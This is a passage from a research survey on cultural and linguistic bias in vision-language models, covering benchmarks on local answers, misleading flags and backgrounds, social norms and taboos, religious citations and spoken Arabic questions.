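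The American answer replaced the local one in 6.5% of responses and appeared unnecessarily beside a correct local answer in 17.5%. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions listed more answers than their untuned versions, and the more they listed, the more often they included the American one. Listing several countries' answers instead of asking which country the user means is therefore not neutral. Among countries that share a language, models tended to overrepresent the more populous ones. For questions in Spanish, they gave answers valid for Mexico or Spain too often and answers valid for Honduras or Bolivia too rarely.

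Those questions came without pictures. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, examined whether language also affects how models interpret images. They define Western bias as a ratio:

bias = score on Western examples / score on East Asian examples

A ratio of 2 means the model does twice as well on the Western examples. The researchers tested existing vision-language models on identifying household objects, answering questions about photographs and naming the emotion that a work of art evokes. On each task, more than 90% of the models had a ratio above 1. Asking in Chinese instead of English lowered the ratio in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

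To find out why, they built VLMs by joining the same image encoder to each of two language models of equal size. Both language models were trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but Llama2's were mostly English, while Baichuan2's were a balanced mix of English and Chinese. The table shows the bias ratio for the art task, first for works to which English and Chinese speakers assigned opposite emotions, one positive and one negative.

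| Language model | Disputed works, English prompt | Disputed works, Chinese prompt | All works, English prompt | All works, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 (mostly English) | 3.45 | 2.47 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| Baichuan2 (English and Chinese) | 2.71 | 1.23 | 1.98 | 1.16 |

A Chinese prompt lowered the ratio for both models, but much more for the one trained on a lot of Chinese text. That training also helped somewhat when the prompt was in English. The VLMs that answered in Chinese had also been trained on Chinese captions, so the columns differ in more than the prompt. However, the prompt language still had an effect when the captions were in both languages. The Llama2 version trained that way had a ratio of 2.65 on all works with English prompts and 1.40 with Chinese ones.

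The disputed works come closest to culture-dependent questions, because the picture stays the same while the expected answer changes with the group. If a model treated the use of Chinese as a sign to answer as Chinese speakers would, its ratio on these works would fall well below 1. Even at the best result, 1.23, the model still agreed slightly more with English speakers than with Chinese speakers. This is a large reduction in bias, as Ananthram and colleagues say, but it looks more like an even split between two perspectives than adaptation to the user.

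On questions about photographs, with Chinese prompts, the ratio was 1.50 for Llama2 and 1.17 for Baichuan2. The difference between the models is more meaningful than either ratio alone, because the questions for English-speaking countries and for China came from different benchmarks, and a ratio above 1 could partly mean that the Chinese questions were harder. Captions in both languages did not consistently reduce the bias on factual tasks, so they were not a substitute for a language model trained on large amounts of Chinese text. The study covers only two languages, and its models are old.

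### Flags, landmarks and street scenes

A picture can contain cues that a country's name does not. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared pictures of people in various settings with sentences describing the same settings. Most of the signal for nationality came from the country's name, while religion and social class depended more on the image. A church in the background may therefore be informative even when the user has named the country, though the background can also mislead.

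*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* introduces ConfusedTourist, a test that adds misleading cues to pictures. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues collected 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries, by their count, and made 5,208 altered pictures containing another country's flag, one of its landmarks or both. In some, they pasted the cue into a corner, at no more than a fifth of the picture's width or height. In others, an image generator placed the object in a new scene with the cue.

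The prompt asked for the object's original name and country of origin, so the added cue did not affect the correct answer. The researchers tested 14 model settings, four of which were GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning or detail. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.43 percentage points with pasted cues and 17.34 with generated scenes. Among the pasted cues, flags lowered accuracy by up to 18.4 points and landmarks by up to 6.9. Adding both lowered it by no more than the sum of their separate effects.

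The longer version, *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), gives results for each model. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the correct country when the cue came from a nearby country, which was usually the harder case. The last column shows how many of the wrong answers named the flag's country when the flag was pasted in.

| Model | Original picture | Pasted landmark | Pasted flag | Flag in generated scene | Wrong answers that followed the pasted flag |
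|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7 | 63.0 | 49.8 | 37.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 55.0 | 34.1 | 24.2 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 57.3 | 31.3 | 19.4 | 91.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.8 | 52.1 | 31.4 | 24.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3 | 47.4 | 19.4 | 14.7 | 95.9 |

The pasted flags give clearer evidence than the generated scenes because pasting leaves the object unchanged, while an image generator may alter the dish when it changes the surroundings. The researchers rated a sample of the generated pictures 4.49 out of 5 for how natural the added cue looked, but they did not rate whether the dish had stayed the same. Some of the additional loss in generated scenes may therefore come from altered objects.

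A flag can also be useful evidence. A dish photographed beside a Thai flag is probably Thai, so a model that cannot recognise the dish does well to use the flag. The results partly fit the idea that models rely on such cues when they cannot recognise the object. Across models and regions, lower accuracy went with a higher share of errors that followed the added cue (a correlation of −0.76). But GPT-4.1 named the right country for 65% of the original pictures and for only 31.3% with a neighbouring country's flag pasted into the corner, so it must have abandoned many answers that it could give from the object alone.

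GPT-5's results suggest that reasoning helps, although Irawan and colleagues report no significant benefit from it. When the picture contained a nearby country's flag, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points with minimal reasoning, from 63.4% to 35.1%, and by 17 points with high reasoning.

The researchers mapped how strongly Qwen3-VL-30B drew on each part of the picture while it processed the prompt. In a picture of adobo with a Brazilian flag, the flag received far more attention than the food. Most of the attention to the image came from a few parts of the prompt, including geographical words such as "country". The researchers then removed suspect words and told the model to judge by the object itself. This often moved attention back to the object and corrected the answer, but in one case it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment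 does not show which one helped. Attention maps also show only where a model draws information from, not whether that information decided the answer.

When GPT-5 was wrong without following the added cue, it named India in 9.1% of cases and China in 6.7%. Those two countries were among the three most frequent wrong answers for every other model too. The researchers suspect that pictures from India and China are especially common in the training data.

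Flags rarely appear beside food, so a more ordinary test would use streets and other dishes. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) built about 23,000 synthetic pictures from 247 foods and 30 countries. Each picture showed a food alone, beside another food, in front of a street or landmark, or with both. They asked ten models to name the food and the country most closely associated with it.

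Adding a background misled the models much more than adding a second dish, lowering country accuracy by a further 13 percentage points and food-naming accuracy by a further 7. On average, 15% of country predictions switched to the country of the added food or background, and another 12% switched to a different country on the same continent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5 but switched to the added item's country more often.

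General clutter does not seem to explain the losses. Kim and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini with an apple, a car, scissors and a teddy bear. These objects generally did no more harm than the cultural cues, and often did less. They also collected 100 real photographs of two foods together. Models did best when both foods came from the same culture, worse when they saw one food alone, and worst when the foods came from different cultures. However, the real photographs did not test backgrounds, which had caused the largest losses in the synthetic pictures.

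The two studies found opposite effects of distance. Flags usually hurt performance more when they came from a nearby country, whereas streets and landmarks hurt it most when they came from another continent. One possible reason is that a flag identifies a single country, and a neighbouring country is a believable wrong answer. A street scene may show only that the setting is somewhere in Europe, which still helps if the food is European. Neither study tested this explanation.

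Telling two smaller models to focus on the food barely helped when the image had a background. Fine-tuning on mixed scenes significantly raised accuracy on single foods with backgrounds, but only from 5.65% to 8.59% for Ovis2.5-9B and from 2.14% to 4.16% for InternVL3-8B. Step-by-step reasoning made the answers less consistent across backgrounds, and the new errors often came from relying more on the background. Spelling out the user's background helped in Miao and colleagues' test because the answer depended on it, but here the image background was irrelevant, and reasoning about it could make the answers worse. A prompt that always tells a model to consider the cultural setting would therefore help with the tagine and table manners, but might hurt when the user only wants to know where the dish comes from.

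### Neurons that respond to one culture

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, looked for parts of a network that matter for one culture and not for others. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. A neuron here is a single value computed inside the MLP part of a layer. The procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers ran CVQA questions about 25 cultures, all in English translation, and recorded which neurons were active when the model answered correctly.
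2. For each neuron, they calculated how often it was active for each culture. Its score was P₁ − P₂, the rate for its most frequent culture minus the rate for the runner-up. A neuron that is active for everything gets a low score.
3. For each culture, they selected the highest-scoring neurons, up to 1% of the total, set them to zero and tested the model on a separate set of questions.

Switching off a culture's neurons lowered accuracy on questions about that culture by 5.52 percentage points in Qwen, 4.33 in Pangea and 1.39 in LLaVA. Accuracy on other cultures fell by less than one point in all three models. Switching off the same share of neurons at random changed accuracy by about one point at most. So in Qwen and Pangea, the selected neurons contribute to correct answers about their culture rather than merely being active when the model answers. The evidence for LLaVA is weak. In Qwen,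 the neurons were concentrated in the first layer and around layers 6 to 8 of 28.

The losses are small. For a culture with 100 to 200 test questions, a drop of 5.52 points is about 5 to 11 answers. Qwen still answered correctly most of the questions it had got right before, so either much of the relevant knowledge lies elsewhere or the network stores it in several places. The search also left out the image encoder and the attention parts of the network.

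The results also do not show that a neuron represents "Ethiopia" or "Brazil" as a culture. Pictures from one country share foods, buildings, clothes and lettering, and a neuron that responds to a certain kind of flatbread would pass the same test. Switching off the neurons for Egypt also noticeably affected questions from the Oromo part of the Ethiopian data, so the effects were not always limited to one country.

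CVQA questions concern the place in the picture, so the models did not have to choose between conflicting cues. Zhao and colleagues found neurons that help answer questions about a culture, but that is different from identifying which culture is relevant. A more informative test would record the same neurons while a model processes an image of an Egyptian dish beside a Brazilian flag. If the neurons linked to Brazilian culture became active and switching them off restored the correct answer, that would be good evidence that they influence whose customs the model applies.

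## Judging conduct by local norms and religion

A model that has identified a user's hosts as Moroccan or Japanese must still judge whether the user's conduct will please them, offend them or go unnoticed. For that it needs the local social norm, a community's shared rule about such conduct. Norms are harder to apply than facts because the right judgment depends on who does what, to whom and where. Chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice offend people at a Japanese dinner table because they resemble an offering to the dead, but the same bowl is a proper offering beside a coffin. A model that has learned only that upright chopsticks are rude will wrongly advise against them at a funeral.

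People also tend to state norms without saying what they forbid. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "men should wait until a woman extends her hand first". This norm allows the handshake but forbids the man from offering his hand first, and a photograph of two people shaking hands doesn't show who offered first.

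### Three verdicts on pairs of pictures

The two koi plates come from NormViz-Bench, which tests whether models can judge conduct from a picture. Yerukola and colleagues built it from 3,272 contrastive pairs covering 1,140 norms in 16 countries. The model sees one picture at a time and labels the behaviour as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. "Significant" means that local people expect or value the conduct, so the table below lists it as "expected". The prompt names the country, so the model doesn't have to infer whose customs apply.

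The researchers made the pairs in four steps:

1. They took 7,463 norms from three text benchmarks. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how well a single picture could show each one, and they kept those that scored at least 7. Rules such as "remain humble" have nothing to photograph.
2. For each remaining norm, GPT-4o described a scene that follows or breaks it, and a similar scene in which the same object has no cultural meaning.
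3. An image generator drew both scenes, or drew one and then changed a detail, such as the colour of a red envelope. For 7.2% of the final pairs, the researchers instead found real images on websites from the country.
4. After automatic filtering, 212 people from the 16 countries checked 8,456 candidate pairs, with three people per pair. A pair survived only if a majority agreed on both labels, the labels differed, both pictures concerned the same norm and neither matched its description badly. Fewer than two in five pairs passed, and customs on which local people disagree probably dropped out.

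In 63.7% of the final pairs, one picture shows expected conduct and the other shows neutral conduct. Both are acceptable, so a model can fail such a pair without giving harmful advice. The remaining 36.3% of pairs include offensive conduct.

The main score is group accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model labels both pictures correctly. Guessing uniformly among the three labels gets both pictures right one time in nine, or 11.1%. The two labels in a pair always differ, so a model that gives every picture the same label scores 0. PaliGemma 2 3B scored 0.0%, and its other results match those of a model that labels every picture "expected".

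A model that never answered "offensive" and guessed at random between "expected" and "neutral" would get a quarter of the expected–neutral pairs right. That would give it a score of about 16% on the whole test, compared with 11.1%. Twelve of the 21 models scored below 16%.

The table gives results for seven of them, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. Precision (P) is the share of pictures given a label for which that label is correct, and recall (R) is the share of pictures that should have a label and receive it.

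| Model | Group accuracy | F1, expected | F1, offensive | F1, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 66.8 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 58.8 | 17.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 61.8 | 20.5 | 42.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.7 | 58.7 | 10.5 | 34.7 |
| Molmo 2 8B | 5.0 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 6.1 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 0.0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash averaged an F1 of 55.8 across the three labels but got only 25.3% of pairs right. Yerukola and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models rely on shallow cultural associations. But much of the gap arises because both pictures in a pair must be labelled correctly. A model that labelled 56% of single pictures correctly, with unrelated errors, would get about 31% of pairs right. F1 is not the same as accuracy, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the unexplained gap is closer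 to 6 points than to 30. A model that often gives both pictures in a pair the same label could produce that gap.

Most models did worst on offensive conduct, the kind that matters most to a guest worried about giving offense. It appears in 18.2% of the pictures, so a model that called every picture offensive would score an F1 of about 31 on that label. GPT-5.2 scored 17.9, so it almost certainly failed to flag most of the offensive pictures. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with a slightly higher F1 on offensive conduct than on neutral conduct.

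Scores were lowest for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. For Kenya and India, 17 of the 21 models scored below their own overall average, and for Indonesia 16 did. The researchers suspect that the training data contain too little from these regions. That can't be the whole explanation, because 15 models also scored below their average for the United States, the same number as for China, Peru and Vietnam, and Egypt was among the four easiest countries, with Brazil, Argentina and France. The norms are probably harder for some countries than for others, and the American score is based on only 92 pairs, compared with 410 for Vietnam.

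The 21 models don't include the generation after Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones may well do better. Greater size alone is unlikely to be enough, since size correlated only weakly with group accuracy (0.26). Further training on NormViz-Train, a companion set of synthetic images, helped two small models but left both below 30%.

### What a written description repairs

A model could fail a pair because it doesn't detect the relevant detail, detects it but doesn't connect it with what it learned about the custom from text, or can't judge the conduct. To separate these causes, Yerukola and colleagues reran the test in two other ways. In one, they gave the model the picture and the text they had used to generate or find it, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice". In the other, they gave it only the text. The table shows group accuracy in percent.

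| Model | Picture | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.6 | 28.1 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 23.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| Mean of twelve leading models | 18.5 | 27.5 | 32.4 |

The researchers infer three faults from this result. Adding a description raised accuracy by an average of 9 points, which they attribute to weak perception, because a description should add little for a model that already recognises what the picture shows. Removing the picture then raised accuracy again, even though it gave the models no new information. They conclude that the picture was interfering with the text, and that models have not learned to match culturally specific images with the corresponding words. Even without pictures, the best model failed more than half the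 pairs. They attribute this to poor normative judgement, which they consider the hardest barrier.

They also warn that the altered tests don't separate the causes cleanly, and they call the results generous upper bounds. The main reason is that a description replaces eyesight but also tells the model which detail to judge, since it mentions the chopsticks and their position but not the tablecloth. GPT-4o also wrote each description to show a norm being followed, broken or absent, so the wording may hint at the answer. GPT-5.2 would therefore probably score below 45.3% with perfect vision but no such help.

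The errors that remain don't all show poor judgement either. The difference between "expected" and "neutral" is often small, and two votes out of three were enough to set a label. A model that calls an envelope culturally significant may have a defensible answer even if the label is "neutral".

The results by label show that models fail for different reasons. GPT-5.2's F1 on offensive conduct was 17.9 with the picture alone, 46.8 with the picture and description, and 56.5 with the description alone. It evidently could apply many of the rules but missed violations when it had to find them in an image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 rose only from 13.8 to 29.9, slightly below the score for labeling everything offensive, so better vision would help it much less than GPT-5.2.

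Real photographs were harder than generated ones. Gemini 3 Flash's average F1 was 58.4 on independently generated pictures, 52.6 on edited ones and 37.0 on real ones. Yerukola and colleagues suggest that real photographs contain more visual noise. But most of the gap remained when Gemini read only the descriptions, scoring 70.4 on the generated items and 51.3 on the real ones. The real photographs may illustrate harder norms, or their descriptions may fit them less well. Results on generated pictures probably overstate how well a model will handle users' own photos.

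### Knowing a rule and bringing it up

NormViz-Bench prompts models directly for a verdict. Users more often want help with something else, such as choosing a gift or wishing someone luck, and the model has to recall the norm without being asked about it. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) tested models both ways. It used 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries, and about five people from the surrounding region judged each one. A pair counted as offensive if at least three people called it rude, offensive or hateful, or if at least one called it hateful.

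Crossing one's fingers is a way to wish someone luck in the United States, but it can offend people in Vietnam, especially women. When shown a picture of a gesture and asked how offensive it was in a named country, GPT-4o flagged 87% of the offensive gesture–country combinations but rated only 42% of the harmless ones as harmless. When asked practical questions such as "Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?", it approved an offensive gesture in 82.8% of cases.

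The two figures come from different sets of gestures, because the practical questions covered only the ten that are harmless or positive in the United States. The change is still too large to ignore. The practical test also counts only countries where the gesture is offensive, so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score. Phi-3-vision's error rate of 12.9% is therefore weak evidence that it knows the customs. All these models are now old.

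GPT-4o flagged too many gestures as offensive in the gesture test but labelled few pictures offensive in NormViz-Bench. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, which would mean that the model isn't judging conduct by a firm rule. The gesture prompt asked for an "offensiveness classification", and three of its four answers were degrees of offence, whereas NormViz-Bench asked about social acceptability and only one of its three answers was negative.

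In the gesture study, Yerukola and colleagues also specified who made the gesture and where, for instance a man at a women's community gathering. This context made the models that already flagged too many gestures even more likely to flag them. They caught 80–94% of the offensive cases but cleared only 15–33% of the harmless ones.

The gap between knowing a rule and using it also appears without pictures. He and colleagues collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories for CulShield, a text-only test. A green hat, for example, suggests in China that a man's wife is unfaithful, whereas people in Saudi Arabia view the colour favourably. From each taboo they derived questions of three kinds:

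- **Knowledge:** may one give a Chinese man a green hat?
- **Over-sensitivity:** may one give a Saudi man a green hat? Only the culture has changed, and the answer is reversed.
- **Trap:** an ordinary request that leads towards the taboo without mentioning it. Someone might, for example, ask for help choosing a green hat for a Chinese friend's birthday.

In English, GPT-4o-mini answered 76.1% of the knowledge questions correctly and wrongly judged harmless conduct to be forbidden in 19.7% of the over-sensitivity questions. It gave a culturally harmful or offensive answer to 71.4% of the traps. When the results are grouped by taboo, the model identified the rule but still broke it in 68.2% of cases, and identified and followed it in only 27.2%.

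Those two figures add up to GPT-4o-mini knowing 95% of the taboos, although it got nearly a quarter of the knowledge questions wrong. The criterion for knowing a taboo therefore seems lenient. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, but it would have to shrink a great deal to disappear.

Several models also broke fewer taboos when the culture in question was distant from those where people speak the prompt's language. For GPT-4o-mini prompted in English, the correlation between cultural distance and violations was −0.47. An obviously foreign setting may make a model more likely to account for customs. If so, a user who asks in English about a culture close to the English-speaking world would get fewer warnings.

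Qiu and colleagues put similar traps into pictures in their benchmark, CROSS, which includes the Iranian wine-glass example. It began with 321 image–question pairs from 16 countries, about shopping, meals and outdoor activities. Two rewordings and one translation of each English question brought the total to 1,284. The table shows the percentages of answers to the English questions in which three of the 21 models showed awareness of the norm and gave advice that complied with it. The first two columns of figures cover norms that mostly hold across a country, and the last two cover a smaller set that includes regional norms.

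| Model | Awareness, national | Compliance, national | Awareness, regional | Compliance, regional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.79 | 60.58 | 40.30 | 42.54 |
| GPT-4o | 20.29 | 25.60 | 6.67 | 7.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.90 | 25.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro explained the reason for the norm in only 37.73% of its answers to the national set. The paper's abstract calls this the compliance score, but the full results show otherwise. The model's compliance fell from 60.58% to 52.43% when the questions were in the local language.

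Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched GPT-4o's compliance score on the national set, although its awareness score was almost zero. Qiu and colleagues read its answers and found that it often hadn't recognised the object, so it made no suggestion that could offend anyone. A compliance score is therefore hard to interpret without the awareness score. CROSS also has no harmless counterparts to its traps, so a model that warned every user about everything would score well.

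On CROSS, Gemini 2.5 Pro's awareness of norms and its compliance with them were almost perfectly correlated across countries (0.96). This is compatible with the gap in CulShield because the two tests measure knowledge differently. CulShield uses a separate, direct question, whereas CROSS checks whether the answer itself mentions the norm. Together, the results suggest that models rarely mention a norm and then advise breaking it, and that they usually fail because they don't consider the norm when answering.

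Absolute failure rates depend heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in CROSS, but in CulShield it gave bad answers to 87.0% of the English traps, the second-worst result of twelve.

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts closer to what people type into a phone. Most of its 6,448 prompts, from six Asian countries, pair a short question such as "Should I gift this?" with a picture, for instance of a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds much like "attending a funeral". Local raters judge each answer separately for safety and for cultural appropriateness. A single "unsafe" label would not distinguish advice to give the clock, which is safe but inappropriate, from advice to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore, which helps the user break the law.

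Their pilot study also shows that the same model can answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next. They gave models each prompt three times and had experts rate the answers. Agreement between the repeated answers on cultural appropriateness ranged from 72.4% to 83.3%, depending on the country and language. The samples were small, at 11 to 40 prompts each, but the results suggest that a user who asks once could get good or bad advice by chance.

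### Religious practice

Religious rules often have written sources, but which rules apply depends on the believer rather than the country. The Hanafi school of Islamic law traditionally permits no seafood except fish, whereas the Maliki school permits nearly all of it. If two Muslims at the same table photograph a plate of grilled squid and ask "Is this halal?", the right answer may be "no" for one and "yes" for the other. Most of these tests use country labels, which cannot capture this difference.

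Models make mistakes on written religious rules even in text-only tests. On IslamicLegalBench, which covers seven schools of jurisprudence, the best model was correct 68% of the time and hallucinated 21% of the time, according to results cited in *JaleesBench* (2026).

*Visual Sanad* (Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud, 2026) is a narrow but well-controlled test that uses images and includes more recent models. Muslims often share Qur'an verses as posters and social-media cards, and they expect the chapter and verse reference to be exact. The researchers paired each of 100 verses in English translation with its true reference and three false ones. They rendered each pairing in six designs, from plain text to a decorated card with the heading "Verified Qur'anic Citation". The model had to say whether the quotation and the reference matched.

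Three-quarters of the 2,400 images contain a false reference. The table shows percentages, and discrimination is 100 minus the sum of the two error rates. A model that accepts everything therefore scores 0, much as a model that always gives the same answer does in NormViz-Bench.

| Model | False references accepted | True references rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 99.83 |
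| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.72 | 0.17 | 95.11 |
| GPT-4o | 14.89 | 1.67 | 83.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.17 | 35.67 | 12.16 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 81.56 | 10.83 | 7.61 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Every model read the printed reference correctly in at least 99.83% of images, so perception was not the problem. The open-weight models (those anyone can download) apparently did not know the verses well enough to check them, and most of these models accepted nearly everything. They could have abstained, but no model did so in more than 0.62% of cases.

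The card's design influenced some models, though not all in the same direction. A "verified" heading raised InternVL3.5-38B's acceptance of false references from 68.67% to 89.33%. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the Islamic version of the heading lowered acceptance from 51.33% to 34.00%, while decoration alone raised it to 66.33%. When told to ignore decoration and headings, Qwen3-VL-32B accepted fewer false references but also rejected more true ones, and it became slightly worse at telling the two apart.

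GPT-5.5 has practically solved this task, at least for English translations, but the task mostly tests memory. A model could recognise every verse and still not warn a user that many Muslims would consider it disrespectful to put a Qur'an on the floor. The closest picture-based evidence on such conduct comes from CROSS and Pluralis, which mix religious norms with legal and social ones. One Pluralis prompt, "Should I take my pregnant wife to a graveyard?", appears in both the Pakistani and the Bangladeshi sets. The difficulty comes from the wife's pregnancy, since a graveyard is an unremarkable place for most visitors. Religious and mythological insensitivity was a more prominent source of risk in the Indian set than in the other countries' sets.

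A model can also fail religious users by leaving religion out. *JaleesBench* describes a study of 27 models and 150 everyday ethical questions, drawn from real chats, about matters such as grief, relationships and honesty. The models mentioned religion less often than the people surveyed expected. They were more likely to mention it in response to abstract questions about existence than practical personal problems, where people rely on it most. The tests of offence would miss this, because an answer that never mentions religion may offend no one and still leave out what the user most wanted to know.

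### Evidence of harm to users

None of these studies followed users to see what happened after a bad answer. In the gesture study, Yerukola and colleagues mention real incidents, but these involved politicians and no AI. Richard Nixon offended local audiences in South America with a double "OK" sign, and George H. W. Bush did so in Australia by making a V-sign with his palm facing inwards. Advice to make such gestures could therefore cause offence too, but these incidents don't show how often people receive such advice from a model or act on it.

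Even the test labels record predicted offence. The gesture annotators judged whether others might be offended, and the researchers deliberately did not ask whether the annotators themselves were. Parrish and colleagues came somewhat closer to recording people's own reactions, because they had local people read the models' actual answers and rate how serious each problem was on a five-point scale. But those raters were doing a job and had nothing at stake in the advice.

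Parrish and colleagues argue that for most of the world's users, the main risk from these systems is illegal or offensive advice in response to ordinary questions, rather than deliberate attacks. This is plausible because far more people ask about gifts and food than try to break a model's safeguards. But the argument rests on how often people ask such questions, and testing it would require records of real conversations and of what users did next.

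## Understanding spoken questions and dialects

The Arabic word *ʿēsh* means bread in Egypt and rice in much of the Gulf. Suppose someone photographs a shared tray with both on it and asks aloud, in Arabic, "Do I eat the *ʿēsh* with my hand?" To answer, the model has to recognize the word and work out which food the speaker means. Most Arabs could tell from the speaker's accent. Whether the model can do the same depends partly on how the system handles sound.

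### Two routes from voice to answer

In a cascade, the VLM receives only the picture and a speech recogniser's transcript of the question. If the recogniser gets a word wrong, the VLM can detect the mistake only from the picture or the rest of the sentence. Even a perfect transcript leaves out accent and tone, although word choice may still show the dialect.

An omni model takes the recording itself as input instead of a transcript. Usually an audio encoder converts the recording into vectors, which the language model processes together with the vectors for the picture. The audio vectors can preserve the accent, but the model can use it only if it has learned from enough speech with that accent.

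*Training-Free Speech-Centric Omni Understanding with Frozen VLMs* (Deria, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) compares the routes by matching five omni models with VLMs from the same families. Each VLM was turned into a cascade by adding OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, without retraining. On a speech test in 21 languages, the cascade had the higher average in all five pairs, by 6.8 to 18.4 points. In Arabic, however, the omni model scored higher in three of the five pairs, with Qwen3-Omni at 79.0 and its matching cascade at 65.6. The cascades gained most in languages that the omni models could barely handle, such as Estonian, so the better route seems to depend on the language and the recogniser.

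Their cascade also discards any stretch of speech that Whisper transcribes with a confidence below 0.65. This filters out background noise, but it could also remove part of a question asked in an unfamiliar dialect. All five cascades did worse on a test that included music and other non-speech sounds. A call to prayer in the background might help an omni model identify the place, but a transcript would probably omit it.

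A model can also answer questions less accurately from speech than from text, even when the words are clear. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), Hsu, Tian and colleagues gave four open-weight models the same questions as text and as speech, without pictures. All four did worse with speech. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in percent.

| Input | Exam questions (SpeechMMLU) | Reasoning puzzles (BBH) |
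|---|---|---|
| Original text | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Speech, taken directly | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Speech, transcribed first | 59.2 | 67.4 |

Transcribing the recordings first helped with the puzzles but lowered the score on the exam questions. Misheard words may not explain the lower score. In a check of 200 recordings from each test, a speech recogniser got fewer than 5% of the words wrong on average, and transcription can also change how the question and its options are laid out.

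Hsu and colleagues then compared the vectors that models computed for spoken and typed versions of the same question. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, these vectors became similar. But on puzzles that Qwen2.5-Omni solved only from text, its last layers favoured the correct answer more strongly when the question was typed. The model had apparently formed similar representations of the two versions but did not use them in the same way. This differs from Venhoff and colleagues' finding that some models recognised the object in a picture too late to recall the fact. In a third model, Qwen2-Audio, the vectors for speech and text showed little resemblance even in the middle layers, so the same loss of accuracy can have different causes.

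Switching from text to speech changed whether Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly on 34% of 1,000 puzzles. It solved 233 only when it read them and 107 only when it heard them, so the net loss of 12.6 points understates how often the results changed. Some of those answers would probably have changed with any rewording.

Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues call the problem "cross-modal instability" in the title of their 2026 paper, *Said Aloud, Read Different*. That paper is the basis for a competition track on spoken questions about pictures from Arab countries, according to *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Pasa, Najjar and colleagues, 2026).

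### The ImageEval spoken track

ImageEval 2026 is a shared task, a competition in which teams receive the same data and organisers score their systems on a hidden test set. ImageEval's *Cultural Grounding in Arabic Multimodal Generation and Understanding* describes the tracks, which use material from OASIS. In the spoken track, a system receives a picture, a spoken question and three spoken options. In another track, it must choose which of three statements the picture supports.

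AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ImageEval Shared Tasks*, tested both routes in English and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal variety used in writing and broadcasting. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 500 development questions, which are read by synthetic voices. Guessing would score about 33%.

| System | Route | English | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct | 97.4 | 78.0 |
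| Gemma 4 12B | Direct | 82.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, reading its own transcript | Cascade | 85.6 | 68.4 |
| Chirp-3 recogniser and Gemini 3.5 Flash | Cascade | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| Whisper-1 recogniser and GPT-4o | Cascade | 90.6 | 79.4 |

The best MSA result came from a cascade, but it used a newer Gemini than the direct test, so the 14-point difference does not show that the cascade works better. In the only comparison that used the same model for both routes, Gemma 4 12B gained 18.4 points in MSA when it transcribed the question before answering. The two routes used different prompts, though; the cascade prompt explained the order of the options and told the model to tolerate small differences in wording. The prompt difference probably explains little of the gain if the English runs used the same prompts, because the cascade gained only 3.6 points in English.

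AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that Gemma's problem with direct speech input is relating the sound to the picture, not recognizing MSA. Their sample transcripts suggest that it also has trouble recognizing the words. One recording asks what kind of embroidery stands out on a costume, but Gemma's transcript asks about arrangements used to classify plants. Its transcript of a question about fresh dates mentions a prisoner. But Gemma answered better from its own transcripts than from the sound, so recognition errors cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment did not test spoken questions without pictures, and the results from Hsu and colleagues show that a model can lose accuracy on spoken questions even when there is no picture.

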